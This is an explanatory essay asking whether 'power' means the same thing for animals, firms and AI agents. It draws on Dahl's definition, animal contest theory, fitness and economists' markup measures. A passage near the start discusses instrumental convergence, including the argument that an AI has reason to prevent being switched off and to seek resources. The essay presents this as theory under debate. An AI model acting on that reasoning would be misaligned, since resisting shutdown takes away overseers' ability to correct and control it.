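# Does power mean the same thing for organisms, firms and AI agents?

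## What does it mean to ask whether power is one thing?

Power, in its broadest sense, is the capacity to cause or prevent effects. Biologists use the word when one animal drives another off food, economists when a firm can raise its prices or sway a legislature, and AI researchers when a system's actions can lead to many different outcomes. Each field has its own ways of measuring power. Whether they all measure the same thing is partly a question about words and partly a question of fact. The question has some practical importance because arguments about the risks of advanced AI often draw on all three fields.

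A baboon walks up to a fruiting tree, the baboon already feeding there leaves, and the newcomer eats. A firm makes 40% of all sales in its market. A software agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, has permission to read and send a company's email, run code on its servers and spend from its account. Most people would call all three powerful, but it is hard to say which is the most powerful. The firm may be, since its decisions affect the most people, but it cannot drive a rival away from food as the baboon can, and the agent could conceivably wipe the firm's servers in a minute. Comparing two baboons at the same tree is easy, but it is hard even to begin comparing the baboon with the firm until someone specifies what each is powerful at and over whom.

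### Why one argument cites animals, companies and AI

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better if it stays in operation, holds more resources and knows more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 wording adds that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these means. Tarsney (2025) takes this wording as the standard one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

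The founding papers on this thesis, by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, make little explicit use of the word "power", as Tarsney notes. Later researchers used the word to cover survival, resources and information, since each adds to an agent's ability to reach its goals. Turner and colleagues formalized that idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

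The reasoning does not depend on what the agent is made of, and its defenders emphasize this. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) starts with a chess-playing robot, which cannot play chess once someone turns it off and so has a reason to prevent that. He says the same logic applies to biological minds, committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. A slide in his earlier talk *Minds Making Minds* (2011) reads "Nothing special about AI here".

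People also use animals and companies as evidence about AI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) judged the empirical evidence from AI systems weak at the time. One researcher interviewed for that work nonetheless found instrumental convergence a very clear argument, and added that some of its effects are visible in human systems and corporations. Carlsmith is more careful in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where the argument rests on power being useful for pursuing objectives, not on an inference from "humans seek power" to "AIs will too". In that version, the baboon and the firm are illustrations, and the argument could survive without them. But anyone who offers them as evidence must also show that what the baboon has is like what the software agent might gain, in whatever respect makes one a guide to the other.

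### Dahl's definition

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl made one of the clearest attempts to define power in general. On his definition, A's power over B is the extent to which A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. This explains why we think a police officer who diverts traffic from its usual course has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, since they would have kept right anyway.

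Dahl turned this into a difference between two probabilities. Let w be something A may do, and x something B may do in response. The amount of A's power, which Dahl wrote M after the German *Macht*, is

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

Suppose the chance that the US Senate votes to raise taxes is 0.4 if the President appeals for the increase on television and 0.1 if the President does not. Dahl's measure of the President's power, M, is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. In Dahl's other example, a student named Jones has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor leaves the chance at 0.01, so M is 0. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 0.99, so M is 0.98. M can be as low as −1. Dahl said a father has negative power if asking his son to mow the lawn reliably makes the son go swimming instead.

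The formula requires some connection between A and B, and A's act must come before B's response. Dahl illustrated why the order matters by imagining a company president whose every new policy wins immediate compliance from the top officials. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to the president beforehand.

Dahl thinks it is hardly informative to say only that A has power over B. A fuller statement gives four characteristics of that power. The *base* is everything A can draw on, such as a President's veto, patronage or charm. The *means* are the acts by which A uses the base, such as threatening the veto or promising a judgeship. The *scope* is the set of responses A can get from B, and the *amount* is the change in probability, M. The table gives all four for the opening cases, using invented numbers.

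| | Baboon | Firm | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | size, strength | 40% of sales, cash | permissions, speed |
| Means | walking up to the tree | threatening to change supplier | recommending a purchase |
| Scope | the rival leaves | the supplier cuts its price | a manager approves the purchase |
| Amount | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

The arithmetic works in every column, although Dahl confined the definition to people and human groups, which would include the firm but exclude the baboon and the AI agent. All three amounts lie on the same scale from −1 to 1. The baboon's is the highest, but it would be absurd to conclude that the baboon is the most powerful of the three.

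Dahl saw this difficulty and did not think it had a general solution. A professor can get ten students to attend a Friday examination with near certainty. The New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the limit. Dahl argued that we can't say who has more power unless we are ready to treat the two relationships as comparable, because no valid method combines scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into one figure. Even scope is hard to compare by itself. On the strictest rule Dahl considered, A's scope is greater than B's only if it contains every response in B's and at least one more, so for most pairs of actors neither scope will count as greater. Dahl therefore left "power comparable" undefined, for each researcher to define to suit the study.

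Even within a single institution, who has more power can depend on the issue. Dahl and two co-workers ranked 34 US senators by how far the Senate's chance of passing a bill shifted with each senator's position, using votes from 1946 to 1954. Senator Byrd, a long-serving member of the Finance Committee, was in the top group on taxes and the bottom group on foreign policy. The reverse was true of Senator Green, of the Foreign Relations Committee, even though the chamber, years and formula were the same.

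In Dahl's scheme, a baboon's strength, a firm's market share and an agent's permissions are all bases of power. Dahl held that comparing bases shows relative power only so far as it lets us infer what responses the actors can get, so large resources that get no response from anyone would not count.

### Power-to, power-over, and wanting either

Much of what the software agent can do falls outside Dahl's formula. It can delete a database, for example, without getting anyone to do anything. Political theorists distinguish *power-to*, an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, from *power-over*, its ability to change what another agent does or gets.

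The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces power-to and power-over through the literature. Thomas Hobbes understood power as power-to, defining it as a person's present means to some future apparent good. Max Weber, like Dahl, understood it as power-over, defining it as the probability of carrying out one's will despite resistance. Some theorists treat power-over as one kind of power-to, namely the ability to impose one's will on others. Others, including Hanna Pitkin, hold that the two are different concepts and that a single account of both is a mistake. So theorists disagree about whether power is one thing even when they consider only human society.

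An agent can have either power-to or power-over without the other. A hermit who learns to grow better crops gains power-to but no power-over. The baboon at the tree has both, since it makes its rival move and gets the fruit. A measure of power-to will therefore sometimes rank agents differently from a measure of power-over, even when both measures are accurate.

Having power also differs from using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Steven Lukes came to describe power as a potential that may never be realized. An AI agent that has permission to delete files has that power even if it never uses it. This makes power hard to measure, because an observer sees only what agents do. A baboon that rarely fights may be weak, or so strong that rivals leave when they see it, and an observer can't tell which just by counting fights.

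Seeking power is different from having it. Someone can gain power without much seeking it, as a lottery winner does, or seek it and get none, like a failed plotter. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's statement conflates two claims: that certain things would help an agent reach its goals, and that agents will in fact pursue those things. Money would further many of Thorstad's own goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad doubts that the leading arguments show that agents will pursue power on a dangerous scale because it is useful. Even if he is wrong, a measure of how much power an agent has, or could use, does not show whether the agent wants more.

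### Measuring something nobody can see

Power is a *construct*, a property that researchers infer from measurements because they can't observe it directly. Skill in French is also a construct, which a teacher infers from the sentences a pupil says. An *operationalization* is a rule for which observation or calculation counts as measuring the construct. One school might measure skill in French by the score on a vocabulary test, and another by how long a pupil can keep up a conversation. The two measures will often agree, but a shy pupil with a good memory will do well on the vocabulary test and badly in the conversation.

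Dahl's Senate study shows how badly a measure can fit the construct it is meant to measure. Applying the definition of power required a record of what each senator did before a vote. No such record existed, so the researchers used the votes themselves. A senator who influenced nobody, but correctly guessed the majority's position each time and voted with it, would therefore rank at the very top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

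The paper closes with an imagined dialogue. One speaker wants to drop the general concept, because power is nothing like mass in physics, and speak instead of "Power 1, Power 2" according to the data each study has. The other replies that the general definition is still worth keeping as a standard, because it shows how each makeshift measure falls short. This reply works well for the Senate, where everyone could agree on what the ideal record would contain. It is weaker across fields, because a biologist and an economist may not share an ideal against which to judge their measures.

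Measures also differ in which comparisons their numbers support. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. From the finishing places in a race, we can tell that the runner in second place beat the runner in fourth, but not by how many seconds. A *ratio scale*, such as weight, has equal steps and a true zero, so we can say that a ten-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram one. We need at least an order to say that one agent is more powerful than another, and a ratio scale to say that it is twice as powerful or that AI systems now hold a tenth of all power. Some pairs of agents may lack even an order, as the professor and the police did.

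### Three readings of "the same thing"

The claim that power is the same thing in organisms, firms and AI agents can be read in three ways, each stronger than the last. The later sections test all three.

The weakest claim is that the three fields use *the same word*. A knife, a musical note and a bend in the road can all be sharp, and nobody looks for a common unit of sharpness. If power is like this, a discovery about dominant baboons gives us no evidence about software.

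A stronger claim is that power plays *the same role in explanations*. Hay, diesel and electricity have little in common as substances, but a horse, a lorry and a train each stop without their supply. That likeness supports predictions, for instance that whoever controls the supply can make demands of whoever depends on it. Similarly, power might be whatever helps an agent reach many different ends and explains why some agents get their way more often than others. Instrumental convergence appears to require this claim and nothing stronger. The claim could still be false if what gets a baboon its way behaves differently, in the respects that matter, from what gets a firm or a program its way.

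The strongest claim is that power is *the same quantity on one scale*. Fuels also meet this standard. Hay and diesel both have an energy content in joules, and a litre of diesel holds roughly twice as much as a kilogram of hay. A famous example from physics is Avogadro's number, the count of particles in a standard amount of any substance, which Jean Perrin determined by several unrelated methods. If power were such a quantity, "the software agent is three times as powerful as the baboon" would be true or false, and someone could in principle find out which.

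## What do biologists measure when they call an animal powerful or fit?

When one baboon gives up a fruiting tree to another, a biologist can see which one left but not why. The newcomer may be a better fighter, be hungrier or have allies nearby. Biologists measure these three factors separately. They also measure *fitness*, the expected contribution of an organism or type to later generations, which is sometimes treated as biology's version of power.

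### Strength and hunger

*Resource holding potential* (RHP) is an animal's ability to win an all-out fight over a resource, not counting its motivation. The biologist Geoff Parker introduced the idea in 1974 and called it "resource holding power". Allen and Krofel (2017), in *Resource Holding Potential*, list the traits that biologists usually count towards RHP, including body size, weapons, physiological state and experience of earlier contests. Most researchers measure one trait, such as body mass, as a proxy for the rest.

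The animal with the higher RHP doesn't always win, because its rival may have more to gain. Parker (2019), in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, restates the 1974 rule for how the two factors combine. Let V be the benefit an animal would get from the resource, and c the rate at which fighting costs it, with both counted in fitness. A better fighter has a lower c, since it takes less damage per minute. Animal B should withdraw from a contest with A if

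V_B / c_B < V_A / c_A.

Each ratio is the length of time the animal could fight before its costs equalled the value of the prize. The table works through one contest, with invented numbers, between a strong baboon that has just eaten and a weak one that hasn't.

| | Strong, well-fed baboon | Weak, hungry baboon |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fruit (V) | 0.02 offspring | 0.10 offspring |
| Cost per minute (c) | 0.004 offspring | 0.010 offspring |
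| V / c | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

Each minute of fighting harms the weak baboon two and a half times as much as the strong one, but the fruit is worth five times as much to the weak baboon, so the strong baboon should withdraw. If both can judge the situation accurately, the strong one will leave without a fight. If both had been well fed, the weak baboon's ratio of the fruit's value to the harm per minute would have been only 2 minutes, and it would have left instead.

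In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein (1981) found that this rule is the only evolutionarily stable strategy when rivals differ in both strength and need. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population follows it, no rare mutant with a different strategy can do better.

*How feedback and feed-forward mechanisms link determinants of social dominance*, by Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues, reviews cases in which need makes up for poor condition in real animals. Male blue-black grassquits, a small songbird, are more aggressive over food when they are in poor condition, and win more often as a result. Food-deprived fruit flies are more aggressive than fed ones. The review also notes that ability and motivation are hard to separate when it comes to body fat, which can make an animal a better competitor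 but also makes the next meal less valuable to it. A researcher who weighs the animals is therefore partly measuring both.

A contest can have a predictable winner even when the rivals are equally strong and equally hungry. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, showed that a population can settle on the convention that whoever found the resource keeps it. Latecomers then retreat because finders will fight, and finders fight because latecomers usually retreat. The opposite convention, that the latecomer wins, can also be stable. Under either convention, an animal wins because of its role, and the same animal would lose in the other role.

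How often animals fight depends on the stakes as well. Suppose that two evenly matched rivals can each either escalate or merely display, that winning is worth V and that an injury costs D, with D larger than V. Two that escalate each have an even chance of winning or being injured, and two that display each have an even chance of winning. An animal that escalates against a displaying rival wins outright. If rivals escalate with probability P, then escalating and displaying pay equally well when

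P(V − D)/2 + (1 − P)V = (1 − P)V/2,

which gives P = V/D. For a prize worth 0.1 offspring and an injury that costs 0.5, the animals should escalate a fifth of the time. If the prize doubles in value, they should escalate twice as often, though nobody has become any stronger.

An animal's record of wins therefore reflects its strength, its needs and the local conventions. On Dahl's definition, the hungry baboon has power over the strong one because it makes its rival leave, but it will lose that power by eating the fruit.

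### Do rivals respond to each other's strength?

Biologists long believed that a weaker animal compares its strength with its rival's and retreats if the difference is large. Their evidence was that contests between badly matched rivals are short, which they took to mean that a much weaker animal quickly notices the difference.

Taylor and Elwood (2003), in *The mismeasure of animal contests*, showed that contests can be shorter between animals that differ more in strength even when neither animal assesses its rival. If each animal persists for as many minutes as its own strength score, whoever it faces, then an animal with a score of 2 gives up against a 9 after 2 minutes, a 5 gives up after 5 minutes, and an 8 gives up after 8 minutes. The differences in strength are 7, 4 and 1, so the larger the difference, the shorter the contest. This happens because a pair with a large difference usually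 contains a very weak animal, which gives up early.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to compare contests in which the rivals differ by the same amount. A contest between a 2 and a 3 should last about as long as one between an 8 and a 9 if animals respond to the difference, but only a quarter as long if each goes by its own limit. Taylor and Elwood concluded that the analyses most researchers had used could not distinguish the two explanations, so many published findings of mutual assessment may be artefacts.

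Whether RHP measures power over others depends partly on whether the weaker animal responds to its rival's strength. If it does, that strength changes its behaviour. If it instead stays until it reaches its own limit, it would have left at the same moment against any opponent that could outlast it, a little like the drivers in Dahl's example who were going to keep to the right anyway.

Some animals use information about rivals. Scientific American's *Social Animals Seek Power in Surprisingly Complex Ways* describes an experiment by the biologist Ryan Earley, who let male swordtail fish watch fights through one-way mirrors. The watchers later avoided the winners and the losers that had put up a good fight, but went after losers that had given in easily. The watchers had not fought yet, so tiredness can't explain this.

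### Power without force

In *Beyond Dominance* (2002), the primatologist Rebecca Lewis argued that biologists had wrongly treated dominance as the only kind of power. She distinguished *dominance*, which rests on force or the threat of it, and so largely on resource-holding potential (RHP), from *leverage*, which rests on having something another party wants and cannot take by force. For example, an animal can steal a weaker one's fruit but not its skill or its support as an ally.

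In the 1970s, the primatologist Frans de Waal studied the chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. Yeroen, an ageing male, had lost the top position to a stronger rival, Luit. He then backed a younger male, Nikkie, and together they overcame Luit. Nikkie became the top-ranking male but needed Yeroen's help to stay there, and Yeroen got mating opportunities that he was no longer strong enough to win alone. Nikkie could probably have beaten Yeroen in a fight, but winning would not have made Yeroen a willing ally.

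In the 1980s, the biologist Eduard Stammbach produced leverage experimentally by training low-ranking long-tailed macaques to work levers that released food for their group. The others learned to follow the trained monkey to the apparatus and groomed it more than before, but its rank stayed the same. A biologist who recorded only which monkeys gave way to which would have missed this change.

Leverage, unlike strength, depends on what other animals want and what alternatives they have. If every monkey in the group learned to work the levers, the trained one would lose its advantage but none of its skill. Likewise, Yeroen's support would have been worth little to Nikkie if Luit had died. We can weigh a monkey or measure its teeth when it is alone, but to measure its leverage we need to know who else is around and what they need.

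Lewis's account fits human politics well, partly because she took her definition of power from Dahl and another social scientist, Herbert Simon. So when a political scientist and a primatologist describe power in similar terms, they may not have discovered the same thing independently. But the definition alone did not guarantee what Stammbach observed. The macaques could have bullied the trained monkey instead, or ignored it until the food appeared.

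### What fitness means

Fitness has several definitions, and two types can rank differently depending on which is used. *Absolute fitness* is the average number of surviving offspring per member of a type. *Relative fitness* compares that number with a standard, often the population's average. If members of one type leave 0.9 offspring each while the average is 0.6, the type has a relative fitness of 1.5, and its share of the population grows even though its numbers fall.

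The ordinary average can be misleading over many generations because populations grow by multiplication. For example, two types of annual plant that reproduce asexually might grow in a place where half the years are wet and half are dry. The invented numbers show how many surviving offspring each plant leaves.

| | Wet year | Dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom-and-bust type | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.95 |
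| Steady type | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The *geometric mean* of two numbers is the square root of their product. The boom-and-bust type is much fitter by the arithmetic mean, but one wet and one dry year together multiply its numbers by 3.0 × 0.3 = 0.9. After ten wet and ten dry years, in any order, 1,000 boom-and-bust plants become about 350, and 1,000 steady plants become about 6,700. Biologists therefore often use the long-run geometric mean to measure fitness when conditions vary from one generation to the next.

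Fitness seems to be more than the number of offspring an organism happens to have. Suppose lightning kills one of two identical twins before it can breed. It would be strange to call the survivor fitter, since the twins differed only in luck. And if fitness were just the number of offspring, the statement that fitter organisms leave more offspring would be true by definition and explain nothing.

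The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered this in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979) by treating fitness as a disposition, like fragility. An organism can be fit without ever breeding, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. They defined an organism's fitness as the number of offspring we should expect it to leave, given its traits and its environment. This definition needs some refinement, because in the plant example the type with more expected offspring in a single year is the one that will dwindle. But the main idea still holds, which is that fitness is a construct and counts of offspring are evidence of it.

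### Do high-ranking animals leave more offspring?

Biologists comparing power with fitness in the field usually start with dominance rank, which they infer from which animals win and which submit. Rank doesn't always reflect resource-holding potential (RHP), an animal's ability to win fights. A male baboon's rank depends on his fighting ability, but a female normally ranks just below her mother. In spotted hyenas, cubs of both sexes inherit a rank below their mother's, while males that join a new clan start at the bottom and mostly move up in order of arrival.

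*The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals* (Shivani, Huchard and Lukas, 2022) combined 444 results from 187 studies of 86 species. It converted each result to a correlation, on a scale slightly stretched so that strong correlations can exceed 1. The average was 0.28, so higher-ranking females generally reproduce more, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reproductive success.

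To show what an effect of 0.28 means, Shivani and colleagues simulated groups of twelve female macaques. When rank matched reproductive success perfectly, the simulated effect averaged 0.88, because some females of different rank still had equal numbers of offspring. When the top two females always did best and rank made no difference among the other ten, it averaged 0.32. The typical result in the data is close to this second case.

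Individual results also varied widely, from −0.89 to +1.33. Two studies of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains found effects on lifetime reproduction of 0.00 and 1.33, the second after excluding major environmental influences. The link was strongest in species such as meerkats, where a single dominant female does most of the breeding. Biologists have studied such species disproportionately often, and statistically significant results were about four times as likely to be published as clearly non-significant ones. The true average is therefore probably lower than 0.28, though Shivani and colleagues doubt that bias explains the whole effect.

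Even how biologists number the ranks affects the result. A hyena that is fifth in a clan of 9 has four superiors, as does one that is fifth in a clan of 41. If we count superiors, they are equal. If we scale rank from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the hyena in the small clan scores 0 and the one in the large clan scores 0.8. *The Effect of Social Rank on Reproductive Traits Depends on Rank Metric* (White, Höner and colleagues, 2026) compared these two measures using 28 years of records on 481 hyenas in Tanzania. The count of superiors predicted four of six reproductive traits much better, which makes sense if what matters is how many others eat first. Scaled rank better predicted the interval between a female's births, perhaps because having more subordinates makes life less stressful.

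High rank can also come with faster aging. *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons* (Anderson, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) estimated the biological age of 245 baboons in Kenya from chemical marks on the DNA in their blood. Top-ranking males looked 10.95 months older than they were, a gap equal to 11.5% of a male's expected adult life. One male rose from 18th place to first in the roughly nine and a half months between two samples, and aged 2.6 years by this measure. Two males appeared to grow younger, and both had fallen a long way in rank. Females showed no such effect, which suggests that fighting for rank, rather than having it, speeds up aging.

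Anderson and colleagues caution that these chemical marks may accompany ageing without causing it. They also note that rank is still the best single predictor of how many offspring a male baboon fathers. High rank seems worth having for males who can withstand the strain, but its net benefit is smaller than you would expect from their mating success alone.

An animal's rank at one moment can also be a poor guide to its lifetime fitness. Strauss and Shizuka point out in *The dynamics of dominance* that if every animal spends some years at the bottom and some at the top, their lifetime fitness could be nearly equal even though rank strongly predicts breeding in any given year. In other cases, small advantages accumulate. In one hyena clan that Shivani and colleagues cite, more than half the females alive in 2009 descended from the female who ranked highest in 1979.

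### Is fitness a kind of power, or what power is for?

Fitness in biology seems to correspond to an agent's final goal, rather than to profit or market share in economics or to the formal measures of power in AI research. In Parker's rule, V and c are both amounts of fitness. Maynard Smith and Parker likewise score every outcome by the change in an animal's expected number of offspring. Strength matters in these models only because it helps to produce fitness, and fitness is not treated as a means to anything else. Strength, rank and leverage therefore correspond to an agent's means.

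A powerful animal can also have zero fitness. If a vet gave the top-ranking baboon a vasectomy, its rivals would still leave the tree when it approached. Its RHP and rank would be unchanged, but its expected number of future offspring would be zero. Conversely, domestic chickens outnumber every species of wild bird because farmers breed so many of them, but a chicken has almost no control over what happens to it.

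The argument depends on the role fitness plays in the theory, as the standard by which biologists judge whether a trait or strategy succeeds. It doesn't depend on what baboons want, so it isn't undermined by the fact that no baboon has fitness as its goal. A baboon wants fruit, mates and safety, and has no idea of leaving descendants.

A better reply starts from the propensity interpretation. If fitness is a disposition to survive and reproduce, then it is an ability to bring about an outcome, which is what power-to means. Offspring are also means to further reproduction, since they produce offspring of their own. A plant that leaves many seeds this year can have more descendants in later years, much as an investor who earns a good return has more to invest.

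This reply does show that fitness is power-to, but only in the narrow sense of an ability to achieve one particular outcome. The ability to win at chess is also a power to do something, but we wouldn't measure how powerful people are in general by how well they play. The power in instrumental convergence has to be useful for many different goals. A baboon's strength comes closer to this, since it helps the baboon secure food, mates and a safe place to sleep. Offspring are a means only to more offspring, so although a good year's seed crop may be a means to long-run fitness, long-run fitness is still the end.

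If this is right, the correlation of 0.28 between rank and reproductive success is evidence about how power affects reproduction, just as a correlation between exercise and length of life would be evidence about the benefits of exercise. So low a correlation would suggest faulty measurement only if rank and reproductive success were meant to measure the same thing, as two thermometers are. Shivani and colleagues found that power usually helps female mammals to reproduce, but by itself it explains only a little of why some leave more offspring than others.

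## What do market share, markups and lobbying say about a firm's power?

The firm in the opening example makes 40% of all sales in its market, but most economists would want to know more before calling it powerful. They usually ask whether a firm can charge more than it costs to serve one more customer, and a firm with 40% of a market may or may not be able to. Whether the firm can also get a government to do what it wants is a separate question, and researchers need different evidence to answer it.

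### From market share to market power

A firm's *market share* is its sales divided by the sales of all firms in the market, so it depends on how the market is defined. A brewery might sell half of a country's stout but only 3% of its beer. Which share matters depends on how many stout drinkers would switch to lager if stout became more expensive.

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) measures how concentrated a whole market is by adding the squares of every firm's percentage share. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal firms would give 1,000, and a single seller 10,000. *New Evidence on Market Power, Profit, Concentration, and the Role of Mega-Firms* (Hall, 2018) applies US Justice Department criteria, under which a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

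*Market power* is a firm's ability to hold its price above marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. Economists express it in two equivalent ways, where P is the price and MC the marginal cost:

Lerner index: L = (P − MC) / P

Markup: μ = P / MC = 1 / (1 − L)

If a firm charges $10 for something that costs $8 to produce, its Lerner index is 0.2 and its markup is 1.25, meaning the price is 25% above marginal cost. A firm with no market power has a Lerner index of 0 and a markup of 1.

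The elasticity of demand for a firm's product is the percentage of its sales that the firm would lose by raising its price 1%. If the firm maximizes its profit, its Lerner index equals 1 divided by that elasticity, so a firm that would lose 5% of its sales has a Lerner index of 0.2. Market power therefore depends on how easily customers can do without the firm. In this respect it resembles the leverage of the macaque that could work the levers more than it resembles a baboon's strength.

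The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described a model in 1838 in which market share and market power go together. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles at whatever level sells the total. When firm i sells one more unit, it earns the price P but also slightly lowers the price of all the q units it already sells. It therefore expands until

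P + q × (dP/dQ) = MC,

where Q is the output of all firms together. Rearranging gives

L = s / ε,

where s is the firm's share, q/Q, and ε is the elasticity of demand for the whole market. A firm with a larger share loses more when the price falls, so it holds back more. The table applies the formula to the four firms, with an elasticity of 2 and a price of $10.

| Share | Lerner index | Markup | Marginal cost |
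|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 1.25 | $8.00 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 1.18 | $8.50 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 1.11 | $9.00 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1.05 | $9.50 |

The average Lerner index, weighted by share, is 0.15. We get the same number by dividing the HHI, 3,000, by 10,000 and then by the elasticity. So in Cournot's model the HHI measures average market power, as long as we know the elasticity. In a market with the same shares but an elasticity of 4, every Lerner index would be half as large.

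The last column shows why the shares differ. The largest firm produces most cheaply, which explains both its share and its high markup, so it would be a mistake to conclude that its size gave it market power.

### Large shares without market power

Cournot's result depends on how the firms compete. Suppose two petrol stations facing each other across a road sell identical petrol, have the same marginal cost of $8 a gallon, and could each serve every driver. If one charges $10, the other can charge $9.99 and take all the customers. Each has a reason to undercut the other until the price reaches $8. If each station then has half the market, the HHI is 5,000, but both Lerner indexes are zero. In Cournot's model with an elasticity of 2, two equal firms would each have a Lerner index of 0.25.

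Now suppose one station cuts its marginal cost to $7.90. It can charge just under $8 and win every customer. Its share is then 100% and the HHI is 10,000, but its Lerner index is only about 0.01, because its rival would start selling again if the price went any higher. More generally, Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, points out that rising concentration can be a sign of either more market power or stronger competition, in which efficient firms gain share.

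*Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (Miller, 2024) summarizes a study of the US cement industry from 1974 to 2019, when producers adopted a larger and more fuel-efficient kiln. The number of plants fell from 163 to 89, and the HHI, a measure of market concentration, rose from 2,171 to 2,895 in a typical county. Markups rose by only about 5%, and average prices did not meaningfully increase. Buyers had fewer plants to choose from, but the remaining plants produced cement at lower cost.

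Markups can also rise while prices hardly change. Miller describes another study of packaged consumer goods, such as cereal and yogurt, in which the average Lerner index rose by about 25% between 2006 and 2019. Inflation-adjusted prices were only 2% higher at the end, and most of the rise in the index came from falling costs. Shoppers had also become less sensitive to price, so firms could keep much of what they saved. Market power grew in this case, but we can only see it by comparing actual prices with the lower prices that stiffer competition would have produced.

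The Lerner index also reflects only the market power that a firm uses. Syverson (2024) points out in *Markups and Markdowns* that a firm has market power if its customers would tolerate a higher price, even if it doesn't charge that price. A landlord who could raise the rent but keeps it low for years may look weak, just as a baboon that rarely fights may.

### Do the economic measures agree?

Hall estimated Lerner indexes for 60 US industries from how much each industry's costs changed when its output changed between 1988 and 2015. Hall then compared these indexes with other common indicators of market power. One was the earning rate, which is profit and interest as a percentage of the value of an industry's operating assets. Another was the share of sales made by the four largest firms in a product market, averaged over the markets in each industry. A third was the share of a sector's workers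 employed by firms with at least 10,000 workers. Hall could make these comparisons only for some of the industries, or for broader sectors.

| Compared with the Lerner index | Cases | Correlation of levels | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning rate | 31 industries | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Sales share of the top four firms | 18 industries | −0.22 (2002), −0.31 (2012) | 0.31 |
| Employment share of very large firms | 19 sectors | −0.14 | 0.19 |

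If all four were good measures of one thing, they would be strongly positively correlated, but there are good reasons for them not to be. A café that charges $4 for a coffee when each extra cup costs $1 to make has a Lerner index of 0.75, but it might still barely cover the rent. In Hall's estimates, pipelines have one of the highest Lerner indexes, 0.71, but an earning rate of just 1%. This combination is plausible because pipelines are expensive to build and cheap to use.

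But the estimates are also very noisy. About 30% of the Lerner indexes came out negative, which Hall considers impossible for the true values. Hall estimates that the true indexes have a standard deviation of 0.11 across industries, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.29. With errors that large, even a perfect correlation between the true Lerner index and the earning rate would appear in the data as only about 0.35. The correlation of 0.08 is therefore weaker evidence that the two measures disagree than it seems.

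Hall argues that this kind of error could explain low positive correlations but not negative ones. But with only 18 industries, chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.31 even if the true one were weakly positive. The study doesn't support using concentration as a stand-in for market power, but it can't show that the two are unrelated.

### The dispute over rising markups

Economists have argued for years over whether US firms have gained market power since 1980. Much of the argument concerns *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020), which estimated that the average markup had risen from 21% above marginal cost to 61%. The median markup did not change. The increase came from firms whose markups were already high, and from customers shifting towards them.

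Companies don't report their marginal costs, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred markups from company accounts. They used the formula

μ = θ × (sales / spending on an input),

where θ is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1% more of an input that it can freely adjust. If θ is 0.85 and a firm spends $70 on the input for every $100 of sales, its markup is 0.85 × 100/70 = 1.21. If the spending falls to $53, the markup rises to 1.60. The result therefore depends heavily on which costs count as spending on the input. De Loecker and colleagues used the accounting category "cost of goods sold". Syverson reports that the rise is considerably smaller if selling and administrative costs count as well.

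Syverson also describes a test by the economist Devesh Raval. A firm has only one markup on a given product, so the formula should give the same answer for every freely adjustable input. Raval calculated markups once from spending on labour and once from spending on materials, using data from several countries, and found that the two were negatively correlated. This is worse than Hall's low correlations, because Raval's two calculations are supposed to measure the same quantity. One possible explanation is that new technology makes some inputs more productive than others, and that this effect varies between firms.

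The formula can also reflect a firm's power over its workers. A firm that is the only large employer in a town can pay its workers less than they add to its revenue. Its spending on labour is then low relative to its sales, so its estimated markup is high even if it has no power over its customers.

In a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) re-examined the original data and found that the code had dropped 27% of the available observations, under restrictions the article did not mention. With those observations restored, the average markup in 2016 was still near the published figure, but almost all of the increase came from finance and insurance. Without that sector, the average markup rose only from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

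The financial firms' markups are hard to trust because the database counts the interest these firms receive as sales but usually doesn't count the interest they pay as part of the cost of goods sold. By this measure, the markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. De Loecker and colleagues replied that outliers among drug manufacturers explained the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed all drug manufacturers and found that the results changed little.

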